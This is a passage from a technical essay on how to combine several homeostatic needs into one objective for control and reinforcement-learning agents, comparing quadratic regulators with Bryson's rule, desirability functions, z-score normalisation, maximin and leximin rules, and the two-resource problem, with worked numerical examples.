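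Higher exponents make the problem worse. Measuring charge in percentages instead of fractions multiplies the battery's term by 100 in a plain sum, by 10,000 in a sum of squares, and by 100 million when $n=4$.

### The quadratic regulator and Bryson's rule

Control engineers meet this problem whenever they design a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems that respond in proportion to their state and to the control applied. Write $x$ for the list of deviations and $u$ for the list of controls, such as heater power or motor voltage. The regulator minimises

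$$J=\int_0^\infty \Big(\sum_i q_i x_i^2+\sum_j r_j u_j^2\Big)\,dt$$

The general version uses weight matrices $Q$ and $R$, which can also penalise combinations of deviations. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the diagonal version above as simple and common. Apart from the control term, the quantity inside the integral is the Keramati–Gutkin drive with $n=2$ and $m=1$, but the regulator's objective penalises the level of the drive and gives no reward for reducing it.

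The engineer solves the algebraic Riccati equation to obtain a matrix $K$ such that the best control is always $u=-Kx$. The regulator therefore responds to all the deviations at once, in proportion to their size, rather than serving one need at a time. Changing a single weight generally changes the response to every need, because all the weights enter the same equation.

Engineers usually have to take a system's dynamics as they find them, but, as *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, the cost function is entirely their choice. Bryson's rule, named after the control engineer Arthur Bryson, is a common way to make it. Hespanha, in *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)*, gives the rule as

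$$q_i=\frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable value of } x_i)^2}$$

with the same formula for each control. Every term then equals 1 when its variable is at the edge of what the designer will accept. For the care robot, the calculation looks like this:

| Need | Deviation | Largest acceptable | Raw square | Scaled square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1 °C | 0.5 °C | 1 | 4 |
| Blood glucose | 3 mmol/L | 1.5 mmol/L | 9 | 4 |
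| Battery charge | 20 points | 20 points | 400 | 1 |

The battery now accounts for one ninth of the total. Recording charge as a fraction instead of a percentage would divide both the deviation and the tolerance by 100, so the scaled square would still be 1.

Bryson's rule removes the units, but the designer still has to judge how much deviation to tolerate in each variable. The rule counts a patient half a degree too warm as exactly as bad as a battery 20 points low if those are the tolerances, and halving a tolerance quadruples the weight. The three-plan example shows how far off a tolerance can be before the choice of plan changes. Suppose food and water have a tolerance of one unit each. Middle has the lowest sum of scaled squares as long as the tolerance for warmth is between about 0.66 and 2.12 units. Below that range Even has the lowest sum, and above it Neglect does. If the right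 tolerance for warmth is one unit, doubling it by mistake would still select Middle, but halving it would select Even.

The regulator can exceed the largest acceptable value whenever doing so reduces the other terms in the sum enough. The care robot's total of 9 could also come from one need at three times its tolerance and two needs exactly on target.

Hespanha writes that Bryson's rule usually gives good results but is often only a starting point for trial and error. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) first sets the four state weights of a controller for a two-wheeled balancing robot by the rule, then multiplies them by 10, 5, 50 and 0.1 to set priorities. Multiplying a weight by $k$ is equivalent to dividing the tolerance by $\sqrt{k}$, so the factor of 50 turns a stated tolerance of 10 degrees into an effective one of 1.4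 degrees. After such tuning, the tolerances no longer describe what the designer would accept.

Reinforcement learning can use the same cost as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) does this for an agent that controls a spacecraft's orientation with flaps and thrusters. Like an agent penalised for the level of its drive, this one could score higher by crashing early. The researchers replaced the cost with a reward that is always at least 0.001, then subtracted a penalty for using the flaps and thrusters, so a step with heavy control can still score below zero.

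### Scoring each need from zero to one

Manufacturers often need a stricter rule than weighted squares, because a product that fails one requirement is worthless however well it meets the rest. They commonly use desirability functions, which turn each property into a score between 0 and 1. Kuhn (2016), in *The desirability Package*, traces the approach to Harrington in 1965 and the usual formulas to Derringer and Suich in 1980. For a variable $y$ with target $T$, lower limit $L$ and upper limit $U$, the score is

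$$d(y)=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{y-L}{T-L}\right)^{s} & L\le y\le T\\[2mm] \left(\dfrac{U-y}{U-T}\right)^{t} & T\le y\le U\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $k$ variables, the total is the geometric mean of their scores, $D=(d_1d_2\cdots d_k)^{1/k}$. The exponents $s$ and $t$ set the shape on each side. At 1 the score falls in a straight line, below 1 it stays high until close to the limit, and above 1 it drops quickly as soon as the variable leaves its target. (NIST's *Multiple responses*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, labels the curves for exponents below 1 convex and those above 1 concave, which is the wrong way round.)

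Each score has no units because it depends only on the fraction of the distance from limit to target that the variable has covered. The geometric mean also removes any remaining scale, a property that *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists among its advantages, so doubling every score for one need doesn't change the ranking. Moving a limit can change it, because the score then reaches zero at a different point.

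The table shows scores for the three plans using straight-line desirabilities, with the same limit on either side of the set point for all three needs. The best plan in each column is in bold.

| Plan | Limit 4 | Limit 5 | Limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | **0.794** |
| Middle (1, 1, 4) | 0 | **0.504** | 0.786 |
| Even (3, 3, 3) | **0.250** | 0.400 | 0.700 |

Under this rule, a need's priority depends on how much room it has left before its limit. With a limit of 5, warmth at a deviation of 4 has one unit of room and food at a deviation of 1 has four, so a small improvement in warmth is worth four times as much as the same improvement in food. At a warmth deviation of 4.9, it is worth 40 times as much. If the limits are very wide, all the needs have about the same room left and the rule behaves almost like a plain sum, which is why Neglect ranks first in the last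 column.

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, gives an example where desirability functions and a weighted sum select different options. The options lie on a curve that bulges away from the ideal point, so the two criteria add up to more at any compromise than at either extreme. Whatever the weights, the weighted sum selected an extreme, with one criterion perfect and the other at its worst. Desirability functions selected compromises, largely because a criterion at its worst value scores zero. A compromise with both criteria at 0.56, on a scale where 1 is worst, scores 0.68.

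A zero on any one need makes the total zero, which prevents the other needs from compensating but also hides how badly a requirement was missed. NIST reproduces an experiment by Derringer and Suich on 20 samples of tyre tread, made with varying amounts of silica, silane and sulphur. A good compound had to meet requirements for abrasion, stiffness, stretch and hardness. Only two samples met all four, so the other 18 have a total of zero. The score therefore does not distinguish a sample that missed only the minimum stretch, with 390 against a required 400, from one that failed on abrasion, stiffness and stretch. Six of the samples came from the same recipe, but their measured stretch varied from 380 to 430, so four score zero and two do not.

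Derringer and Suich could still find a good recipe because they fitted a formula to each property and searched the formulas instead of the samples. Their best recipe scored 0.34, 1, 0.49 and 0.76 on the four properties, for a total of 0.596. An agent that learns by trial and error often has no such formulas to search. Suppose food and warmth are both past their limits. The total stays at zero if the agent restores food to its set point, if it halves the deviation in warmth but leaves it past the limit, or if it lets water run out. An agent rewarded for raising the total therefore receives no signal until it brings the last need back within its limits, and it has to find the whole sequence of actions by chance. Because the total is never negative, the agent has no incentive to die early, but it also has no incentive to stay alive while the total remains at zero.

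Smooth scores that never quite reach zero solve much of this problem. The statistics program JMP avoids the Derringer–Suich formulas because their corners can hamper its optimiser (JMP, *Construction of Desirability Functions*). *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used smooth scores to train language models that modify drug molecules. Each task requires the model to improve some properties and keep others within a margin of their starting values. The score for a property that must stay within its margin is the product of two S-shaped curves. It is close to 1 inside the margin, 0.5 at either edge, and close to zero well outside.

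If the steepness of the curves is exactly five divided by the margin, a property one full margin past the edge scores 0.007. With four properties and the rest near 1, the total is about 0.29 with one such breach and 0.08 with two. Repairing one of two breaches therefore more than triples the reward, whereas with Derringer–Suich scores the reward would stay at zero.

Before reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues' model succeeded on 33.7% of test molecules, meaning that it improved the target properties without disturbing the others. Training on the arithmetic mean of the properties reduced this to 24.2%, since the model improved the easy properties at the expense of the rest. Training on the geometric mean instead gave 39.7%, and adding the S-shaped scores gave 48.9%, so the combining rule and the scaling both contributed to the improvement. Software estimated the properties, and the tasks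 came from a single benchmark.

### Bands with no penalty inside them

A designer can also give each need a tolerance range and apply no penalty within it. The agent then doesn't waste effort correcting harmless deviations, but it also has no incentive to stay near the middle. If the reward penalizes effort at all, the agent drifts to whichever edge takes the least effort to hold.

For example, suppose a room should be between 18 and 22 °C, each degree of warmth adds a heating penalty of 0.5, and a temperature below 18 °C adds the square of the shortfall. The total penalty is lowest at 17.75 °C, because the square of a small shortfall is very small. If a draught makes the room one degree warmer or colder than planned, with equal probability, the average penalty is lowest when the agent aims for 18.5 °C. An agent that ignored the draught would therefore aim 0.75 °C too low. With a plain quadratic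 penalty and no band, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* notes that noise raises the lowest penalty a controller can achieve but does not change which actions are best.

A designer can prevent the drift by adding a weak quadratic penalty inside the band, or by making the band much narrower than the range the agent can survive. The human body is like the second option, since sweating and shivering begin at body temperatures only a few tenths of a degree apart.

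Bands with sudden edges also make learning harder. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies to fly simulated aircraft along a path, using a reward of 1 for each error within a tight tolerance, 0.3 within a looser one and 0 otherwise. Most of the policies did worse than with a smooth reward, although one network design did almost as well.

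The smooth reward they compared it with also has a problem. It adds up terms of the form $k_1e^{-k_2|x|}$, one for each error $x$, and each term is steepest at zero error and flattens as the error grows. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same form and describes it as a way to keep errors within bounds without punishing small deviations. But with its settings for the aircraft's orientation, reducing an error from 0.1 to 0 earns nearly 60 times as much as reducing it from 2 to 1.

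An equally weighted sum of such terms ranks Neglect first among the three plans for every positive value of $k_2$. Each term penalizes the first unit of deviation most, so the total penalty is lowest when all the deviation is in one need. This does little harm to an aircraft that is already close to its course, but a homeostatic agent with the same reward would tend to give up on any need that had fallen far behind.

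### When too little is worse than too much

Bryson's rule has one tolerance per variable, so it penalises a shortage and an excess of the same size equally. For blood glucose this is wrong. Low glucose can cause unconsciousness within minutes or hours, whereas moderately high glucose does most of its damage over years. In the 1990s Boris Kovatchev and colleagues devised a risk function for people with diabetes that reflects this. With glucose $g$ in mg/dl, it is

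$$f(g)=1.509\,\big[(\ln g)^{1.084}-5.381\big],\qquad \text{risk}=10\,f(g)^2$$

The risk is zero at about 112.5 mg/dl. It is about 7.7 at both 70 and 180, and about 22.5 at both 50 and 250. A reading 62.5 below the zero point is therefore about as risky as one 137.5 above it.

The function transforms glucose nonlinearly and then squares the result, so an agent can add this risk to the scaled squares of other needs, using a weight that matches it to their tolerances. A linear-quadratic regulator cannot use this risk directly, because a system that is linear in glucose is not linear in $f$. Desirability functions handle asymmetry more simply, since the two limits need not be equally far from the target. With a target of 100 and limits of 50 and 250, linear scores give 0.5 to both 75 and 175.

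When outcomes are uncertain and a shortage does more or less harm than an equal excess, the agent should aim away from the set point. Suppose the penalty is four times the square of a shortage but only the square of an excess, and random variation moves the level one unit up or down with equal probability. The average penalty is lowest if the agent aims 0.6 units above the set point. An observer who measured only the average level would conclude that the agent was regulating badly.

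### Rescaling by what the agent has observed

Setting tolerances requires knowledge of the need, which many learning systems avoid by measuring the spread of each signal instead. They usually use the z-score, which subtracts the mean of past values and divides by their standard deviation. *K-Score* (2026) describes how reinforcement-learning systems keep running estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and how those estimates can fail when the distribution of rewards shifts during training.

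Z-scores can hide a serious shortage from a homeostatic agent. Suppose an agent's food deviation has averaged 9 for months, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while its water deviation has averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Today food is off by 9 and water by 2. Because the chronic food shortage has become the baseline, the z-scores are 0 for food and 1 for water, and an agent that serves the need with the highest score will look for water. If the agent had starved gradually, a running average would have adjusted to the growing shortage.

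*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every value or multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the z-scores unchanged. Two different values therefore always get z-scores of 1 and −1, however large or small the gap between them. When the agent merely adds z-scores, subtracting the mean is harmless because it shifts every option equally. Dividing by the spread does lose important information, and in the example it makes a change of 0.1 in food count as much as a whole unit of water. Under a rule that gives larger deviations more priority, subtracting the mean also does harm, because it removes the deviation's size, which the rule depends on.

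Language-model training gives the clearest recent examples. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of answers to one question and converts their total rewards to z-scores. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) showed that this discards differences between rewards. In a group of two answers, if one satisfies neither of two requirements, the other gets the same z-score whether it satisfies one or both. Computing z-scores for each reward separately and then adding them preserves this difference, and it improved correctness and formatting on a tool-use task. Ignoring the absolute level of reward is reasonable here because training only needs to compare answers within the group.

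The method still cannot detect a failure that every answer shares. In *SLIC* (2026), which trains models to design analogue circuits, a reward that does not vary within the group contributes nothing to the update, so a safety reward would have no effect if every answer were equally unsafe. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI caregivers for people with dementia, observes that the effect could be large if only a few answers were unsafe. It also lists as a limitation that safety becomes only one of five normalised rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) points out more generally that z-scoring amplifies a signal according to its variance within the group, regardless of its magnitude. Variance is a poor guide to importance, since a vital need varies little both when the agent regulates it well and when the agent has neglected it for a long time.

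Rescaled objectives still need a good combining rule. When Gao and colleagues computed z-scores for each molecular property separately and averaged them, the success rate was 9.5%, lower than with averaged raw properties. A rule that gave most weight to the lowest z-score raised it to 37.3%. Liu and colleagues found that adding weights after normalising often failed to set the intended priorities, because the model kept improving whichever reward was easiest. For a need with known limits, dividing by a fixed tolerance avoids the shifting baseline. If the limits are unknown, a designer could measure the spread once, while the agent is healthy, and divide by that fixed value.

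### Wrong and unreachable set points

All these methods measure distance from a target, and an error in one target affects the other needs. Suppose an agent is 6 units short of both warmth and water and has 10 units of energy, each of which can reduce one deviation by one unit. To minimise the sum of squared deviations, it spends 5 on each and ends up one unit short of both. If the designer sets the warmth target 8 units too high, the agent computes deviations of 14 and 6, so it spends 9 units on warmth and 1 on water. It computes a final deviation of 5 in each, but it is actually 3 units too warm and 5 units short of water.

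The error of 8 in warmth has moved both warmth and water 4 units from where they would have been. A tighter tolerance for warmth would make the effect on water larger. If warmth had half the tolerance of water, the agent would spend all its energy on heating and none on water.

The effect of a target the agent can never reach depends on the rule. Under a sum of squares, a need that is stuck at the same deviation whatever the agent does adds a constant and doesn't affect the trade-offs among the other needs. If the agent can still make small gains on it, the need keeps drawing energy from the others indefinitely. With the Keramati–Gutkin drive and $m>1$, even a stuck need permanently lowers the reward for relieving the others. With Derringer–Suich desirabilities, if no reachable state brings warmth within its limits, the total is zero in every state the agent can reach, so the agent has no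 reason to eat or drink.

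## Serving the worst-off need first: maximin rules

As the exponent $n$ in the drive function grows, the largest deviation comes to dominate the total. Maximin rules go straight to that limit. They rank each option by its worst-served need and choose the option in which that need is served best. For deviations, where smaller is better, the agent picks the plan $p$ that solves

$$\min_p\,\max_i\,x_i(p)$$

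The largest deviation is 5 under Neglect, 4 under Middle and 3 under Even, so maximin chooses Even. No gain in food or water can make up for even the smallest loss in the worst-served need. A maximin agent will therefore move satisfied needs off their set points whenever this helps the worst-off need, until they are nearly as badly off. A tolerance range of one unit doesn't change the choice, since the worst deviations become 4, 3 and 2.

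The units still matter. The table divides each deviation by its tolerance, as in Bryson's rule, and gives each plan's largest scaled deviation. Food and water have a tolerance of one unit. The best plan in each column is in bold.

| Plan | Warmth tolerance 1 | Warmth tolerance 2 | Warmth tolerance 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.5 | **0.83** |
| Middle (1, 1, 4) | 4 | **2** | 1 |
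| Even (3, 3, 3) | **3** | 3 | 3 |

The rule's choice changes from Even to Middle at a tolerance of about 1.33, and from Middle to Neglect at 5. A designer who misjudges a tolerance by a third can therefore end up with a different plan, even though the rule has no weights to set.

Maximin also leaves ties. It ranks deficits of (3, 3, 3) and (3, 0, 0) equally, so an agent may stay hungry and thirsty even when that does nothing for its worst need. Such ties are common. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023), which studies agents that divide resources without communicating, notes that there are typically several maximin allocations.

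Leximin breaks the ties that maximin leaves. In the procedure from *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), the agent keeps only the options with the best worst-served need, then among those keeps the ones with the best second-worst need, and so on. It would choose (3, 0, 0) over (3, 3, 3), and it never chooses an option that another one Pareto-dominates. The order of comparison depends on how badly off each need is at the time, so no need has a fixed priority. Minimising a sum of exponentials, one of the smooth approximations to maximin, can also approximate leximin. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) proved that this method converges to the leximin solution if the set of options meets a stability condition, but that some entries can converge far more slowly than others.

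### When food and water are in different places

Suppose an animal spends each of two days at a berry patch that yields 3 units of food, a pool that yields 3 units of water, or a marsh that yields 1 unit of each. These yields come from a gamble and a certain outcome that Roijers and colleagues compared. The maximin rule scores the two days by the smaller of the food and water totals.

| Policy | Totals of food and water | Smaller of the two average totals | Average of the smaller total |
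|---|---|---|---|
| Patch both days | (6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Marsh both days | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a coin each day | (6, 0), (3, 3) or (0, 6) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Patch, then pool | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

The third column averages the returns over runs and then takes the minimum, $\min_k \mathbb{E}[R_k]$. The fourth takes the minimum within each run and then averages, $\mathbb{E}[\min_k R_k]$, which is never larger. The coin scores very well on the first measure but worse than the marsh on the second, because half the time the animal goes to the same place twice and gets none of the other resource. An animal gets only one run, so the expected minimum is usually the better measure for it.

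Both measures favour alternation, but alternation requires memory. An agent that starts every day in the same den and chooses actions only by its location has to do the same thing each day or randomise. Several algorithms for non-linear rules therefore add the rewards collected so far to the agent's state. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that letting the choice of action depend on past rewards worked better than a fixed choice per state when the aim was a high geometric mean. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, track both time and accumulated reward, and prove that their method comes close to the best possible expected score for smooth rules and a fixed number of objectives. A homeostatic agent already has some of this memory, since its current thirst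 reflects how much it has drunk.

The same question about averages arises with leximin. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) applies leximin to lotteries by comparing each party's expected utility, so a lottery can count as the fairest choice even if every outcome leaves someone with nothing.

Both measures first add up each need over the run, which can hide a short, severe shortage. Monthly scores hid excessive daily doses in the same way in the scheduling experiment by Mertens and colleagues. To prevent this, the designer has to take the minimum over time steps as well as over needs.

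### Learning a maximin policy

The best-known recent method comes from Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They solve

$$\max_\pi\,\min_k\,J_k(\pi)$$

where $J_k(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ on objective $k$, so theirs is the minimum of expected returns. Standard learning algorithms can't handle the minimum directly. Park and colleagues show that the problem has the same value as

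$$\min_{w}\,\max_\pi\,\sum_k w_k J_k(\pi),$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the worst objective, which turns the inner minimum into a choice of weights. The order of the two steps can then change because the returns that randomised policies can achieve form a convex set. For any fixed weights, what remains is an ordinary problem with one reward.

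In the earlier example, suppose the agent now chooses between the patch, the pool and the marsh every day forever, with weight $w$ on food and $1-w$ on water. The highest weighted reward it can earn in a day is the largest of $3w$, $3(1-w)$ and $1$. This is smallest at $w=\tfrac12$, where it equals 1.5, and choosing between the patch and the pool by coin toss each day earns 1.5 of each resource on average. But these weights aren't enough to determine the right policy, because the patch and the pool tie and an ordinary learner could always choose the patch and never drink.

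Park and colleagues fix this by adding a small reward for entropy, or randomness in the choice of action, much as Lu and colleagues added a concave term to keep their policies away from the corners. With an entropy coefficient $\alpha$, the agent chooses the patch and the pool with probability $1/(2+e^{-1/(2\alpha)})$ each. At $\alpha=0.1$, it chooses each of them 49.8% of the time and the marsh 0.3% of the time.

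The algorithm finds the objective weights without a model of the environment. In each iteration, it trains a value network on the weighted reward, makes 20 copies of the network, shifts the objective weights slightly at random for each copy, and trains each copy for one step. A linear fit to the 20 estimated values gives the slope with respect to each weight. The slope for an objective is roughly the return that the current policy earns on it, so moving the weights downhill shifts weight from objectives that are doing well to those that are doing badly.

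They compared it with a learner that maximises the average of the objectives and with one that targets the expected minimum.

| Test | Park's method | Expected minimum | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: items of type 1 and type 2 | 0.96, 2.88 | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.76, 2.56 |
| Conservation: sea otters and their prey | 27, 38 | 22, 29 | 4, 87 |
| Traffic lights: return of the worst direction | −1455 | −1837 | −2397 |

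In the traffic test, four times as many cars came from the north and south as from the east and west, and the returns were negative waiting times. The method learned weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When Park and colleagues switched off the weight learning, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again.

The maze holds one item of type 1 and three of type 2. The expected-minimum learner did badly because its estimate of the minimum stays at zero until it has collected both types, which rarely happens early in training. A desirability product is flat in the same way when two needs are both past their limits. Park's agent got close to the best possible result of (1, 3), but maximin doesn't fully explain this. Type 1 can never score above 1, so maximin ranks (1, 1) and (1, 3) equally, and the solution of the weight problem puts all the weight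 on type 1. The agent collected nearly all the type 2 items anyway, perhaps because the weights start out equal and change gradually.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) states that the best policy under any non-decreasing utility function is Pareto-optimal. When the utility function is the minimum, this holds only after ties between policies with the same highest minimum are broken.

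### Faster and steadier training

Byeon and colleagues treat the problem of choosing weights as a game in which a learner picks the policy to raise the weighted return and an adversary picks the weights to lower it. An older method, GGF-PPO, is a special case in which the adversary always puts all its weight on one objective, so the policy in effect trains on whichever objective is currently worst. GGF-PPO's weights can jump from one objective to another at every batch. Theory guarantees only that the average of its successive strategies converges, so the current policy can keep oscillating.

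Byeon and colleagues restrain the adversary in two ways. They penalise it for moving far from its previous weights, and they reward it for spreading the weights out. The new weights then follow from a formula, with $V_k$ the current value of objective $k$:

$$w_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_k^{\,\beta}\,e^{-(1-\beta)V_k/\tau_w}}{\sum_j w_j^{\,\beta}\,e^{-(1-\beta)V_j/\tau_w}}$$

Here $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights is kept, and $\tau_w$ sets how evenly the weights are spread. This version, ERAM, comes with a proof that the policy itself converges on problems small enough to fit in a table. The second version, ARAM, gives extra weight to objectives whose rewards correlate with those of the worst one. In simulated traffic at a four-road junction, the worst objective scored as follows.

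| Method | 4 objectives, even traffic | 4 objectives, uneven traffic | 16 objectives, uneven traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | **−1160** | **−2696** | **−15043** |
| ERAM | −1387 | −2732 | −17334 |
| Park and colleagues | −1681 | −3510 | −23663 |
| GGF-PPO | −1731 | −3501 | −21663 |
| Expected minimum (GGF-DQN) | −1838 | −3053 | −17792 |
| Plain average | −2774 | −4245 | −27499 |

With uneven traffic, Park's 2024 method did worse than GGF-DQN, which optimises only a lower bound on the quantity that the table reports. Park's method optimises that quantity directly, but this helped only once training was stable. The new methods also need less computation. On the first scenario, ERAM trained in 111 minutes, compared with 346 for Park's method. It uses about 14,000 network parameters for each weight update instead of 274,000, because it doesn't need the 20 network copies.

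*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns maximin and related policies from a fixed set of recorded data, which is useful when an agent can't safely learn by letting itself get thirsty. *AETDICE* (2026) also handles recorded data and covers both orders of averaging, which again call for different policies in its two-step example. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) learn a set of policies for different preferences, and report that both randomising and remembering past rewards made the results fairer across objectives.

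### The two-resource problem

Biologists and roboticists studied a very similar question decades earlier. In the two-resource problem, an agent has two internal levels that constantly fall, such as energy and water, and must replenish them at two separate places before either reaches a lethal limit. The ethologist David McFarland used the problem to study how animals divide their time and later, with Emmet Spier, to design robots that must stop work to refuel.

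Always acting on the largest deficit is the obvious way to serve the worst-off need first, but it can kill the agent. Suppose food and water are 6 steps apart and both deficits grow by 1 at every step. A mouthful takes one step and removes 6 units from its deficit. The agent starts at the food with both deficits at 10, and stays put when they tie. It eats once, which leaves deficits of 5 in food and 11 in water, then walks to the water. When it arrives, the deficits are 11 and 17. It drinks once, and both are 12. It drinks again, and food is now worse, at 13 against 7, so it walks back and arrives with a food deficit of 19. When it next reaches the water, its water deficit is 21, up from 17 on the first visit.

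The deficits rise because the agent never takes more than two mouthfuls per visit. Walking raises both deficits equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged, while each mouthful shifts it by 6. After two mouthfuls the other need is worse, so the agent leaves, however far away the other source is. Each visit supplies 12 units, but the two needs together use up 16 during the 8 steps of walking and eating. With a lethal limit of 30, the agent dies on its eighth trip. With three mouthfuls per visit, supply would match use.

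Maximin as a goal does not require dithering, which means switching too often between needs of similar urgency. An agent that planned ahead to keep its largest deficit small over the whole run would stay for another mouthful even while a different need was worse. Acting on the worst need at each moment is a shortcut that fails because it ignores what the agent loses by switching.

Spier and McFarland (1997) found that the simple cue-deficit rule can solve a two-resource problem. The agent multiplies each deficit by the strength of the cue for the matching resource, which is high when the resource is close, and pursues the resource with the larger product. In the example, suppose the cue is $1/(1+\text{distance})$, so it is 1 at the source and 1/7 at the other end. The agent eats until its food deficit is nearly gone, because at the food source a water deficit of 11 gives a product of only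 1.6. Its deficits on successive arrivals are 18, 16 and 15, then alternate between 16 and 15 indefinitely. By the maximin standard, which is the size of the worst deficit, this rule does better than always serving the worst need.

The cue-deficit rule still responds only to the present moment, without estimating what a trip will use up. Because it multiplies cue by deficit, a resource that the agent can't perceive counts for nothing, however badly the agent needs it. *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model* tested a simulated animal on that case, with two resources that it could not see at the same time, and compared a version that could navigate by a map with one that only approached what it saw. In another experiment, the animal could take a short path to one resource or a longer path to two resources that served different needs. An agent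 that considers only its worst need has no reason to take the longer path, even if one trip along it would replace two.

Another remedy is for the agent to keep serving one need until the other is clearly more urgent. The mice that were both hungry and thirsty seem to do something like this, since they ate and drank in long bouts. The roboticist Benoît Girard and his colleagues gave a robot a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that may help animals select actions, and had it "survive" in a laboratory arena. It avoided dithering and saved energy compared with a robot that followed the strongest drive. *Analyzing the Performance of Winner-Take-All and Voting-Based Action Selection Policies* (Avila-García, Cañamero and te Boekhorst, 2003) compares selecting the strongest drive with letting the drives vote, also on the two-resource problem. Researchers in this line of work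 judge an agent by how long it lives, how comfortable it is overall and how balanced its needs are, and a rule that does well on one of these measures may not do well on the others.

Needs can also conflict because meeting one worsens another. In *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018), a robot had to charge its battery in a place that also heated it, and it failed if the battery ran out or its temperature reached a maximum. It alternated between searching for the light and fleeing from it. Some switching is unavoidable here, but the robot can vary how much it charges each time. Charging for longer means fewer trips but brings it closer to overheating.

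### Needs that hardly respond

The most serious objection to maximin is that it can make an agent spend all its effort on a need it can barely improve. Suppose that this effort could reduce the agent's warmth deviation from 6 to 5.9 or its water deviation from 5 to 0. A maximin agent spends everything on warmth and leaves water at 5. A leximin agent does the same, because under leximin the second-worst need matters only when the worst ones tie.

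If the agent instead can't change warmth at all, every option has the same worst deviation, so maximin ranks drinking and not drinking equally. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst deviation, so the agent goes to the water. The effect may be worse during training, because a method like GGF-PPO, which trains only on the objective that is currently worst, would keep training on warmth and learn nothing about finding water.

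Byeon and colleagues reduce this problem by spreading the weight across needs. If the values stay fixed, the weights converge to values proportional to $e^{-V_k/\tau_w}$. With deviations of 6, 2 and 2 and $\tau_w=2$, the hopeless need gets 79% of the weight and the other two share 21%, so the agent still learns something about them.

Another reply is to have the agent compare relative improvements. *Maximin Relative Improvement* deals with groups of people who share one predictive model, and ranks outcomes by how much each group gains relative to what it could gain. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory. If deviations fall in proportion to effort, the agent with cold and thirst would split its effort equally, giving each need half its possible improvement and leaving deviations of 5.95 in warmth and 2.5 in water. That is much better than 5.9 and 5, although half the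 effort still goes to warmth, which hardly improves.

A designer could also have the agent drop a need from the comparison after failing to improve it for long enough. But the agent may not have learned how to meet that need yet. For example, an animal that has never found shelter, and so has always failed to get warm, would drop warmth from the comparison and stop looking for shelter.

### Large gains that count for nothing

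Maximin and leximin both prefer deficits of (3, 3, 3) in warmth, food and water to deficits of (3.1, 0, 0). In the conservation test, Park's method raised the worse-off population from 4 to 27 but lowered the total of both populations from 91 to 65. Whether such trades are good depends on what the objectives represent. Saving an endangered species may be worth losing many prey, but a tenth of a degree of warmth isn't worth being hungry and thirsty.

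For needs with set points, unlike open-ended objectives, the loss at least has a limit. Food at its set point can't improve any further, so the agent gives up at most 3 units each in food and water by choosing Even.

Rounding deviations to whole units before applying leximin helps with near-ties. For example, 3.1 becomes 3, so the worst needs tie and the agent chooses the plan with food and water satisfied. But rounding has sharp cutoffs too, since 3.4 and 3.6 end up a full unit apart. The generalised Gini function, which Siddique and colleagues use, avoids cutoffs by sorting the needs from worst to best and giving each place in the order a weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Middle has the lowest score, at 2.8 against 3.0 for the other two plans, so the agent chooses it. With 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, Neglect, Middle and Even score 4.5, 3.7 and 3.0, so the agent chooses Even, as it does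 under maximin. The designer has to decide how steeply the weights fall. Plain maximin makes this decision implicitly by putting all the weight on the worst need.

### Too many needs to act

With many needs, almost every action will make at least one worse. If an action has a 5% chance of harming each need, independently of the others, its chance of harming at least one is 14% with three needs, 64% with twenty and more than 99% with a hundred. An agent that judges each action by its worst effect on any need, compared with doing nothing, will then do nothing. Thresholds can also lead an agent to do nothing, for somewhat different reasons.

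Much of this reluctance to act comes from scoring changes in the deviations when the agent should be scoring their levels. For example, an agent might have deviations of (5, 1, 1) and an action that would change them to (4, 2, 1). If the agent scores changes, the worst effect is an increase of 1, so it refuses. If it scores levels, the worst deviation falls from 5 to 4, so it acts. Harm to a comfortable need then doesn't count until that need becomes the worst one. Doing nothing also stops looking safe, because food and water run down while the agent waits.

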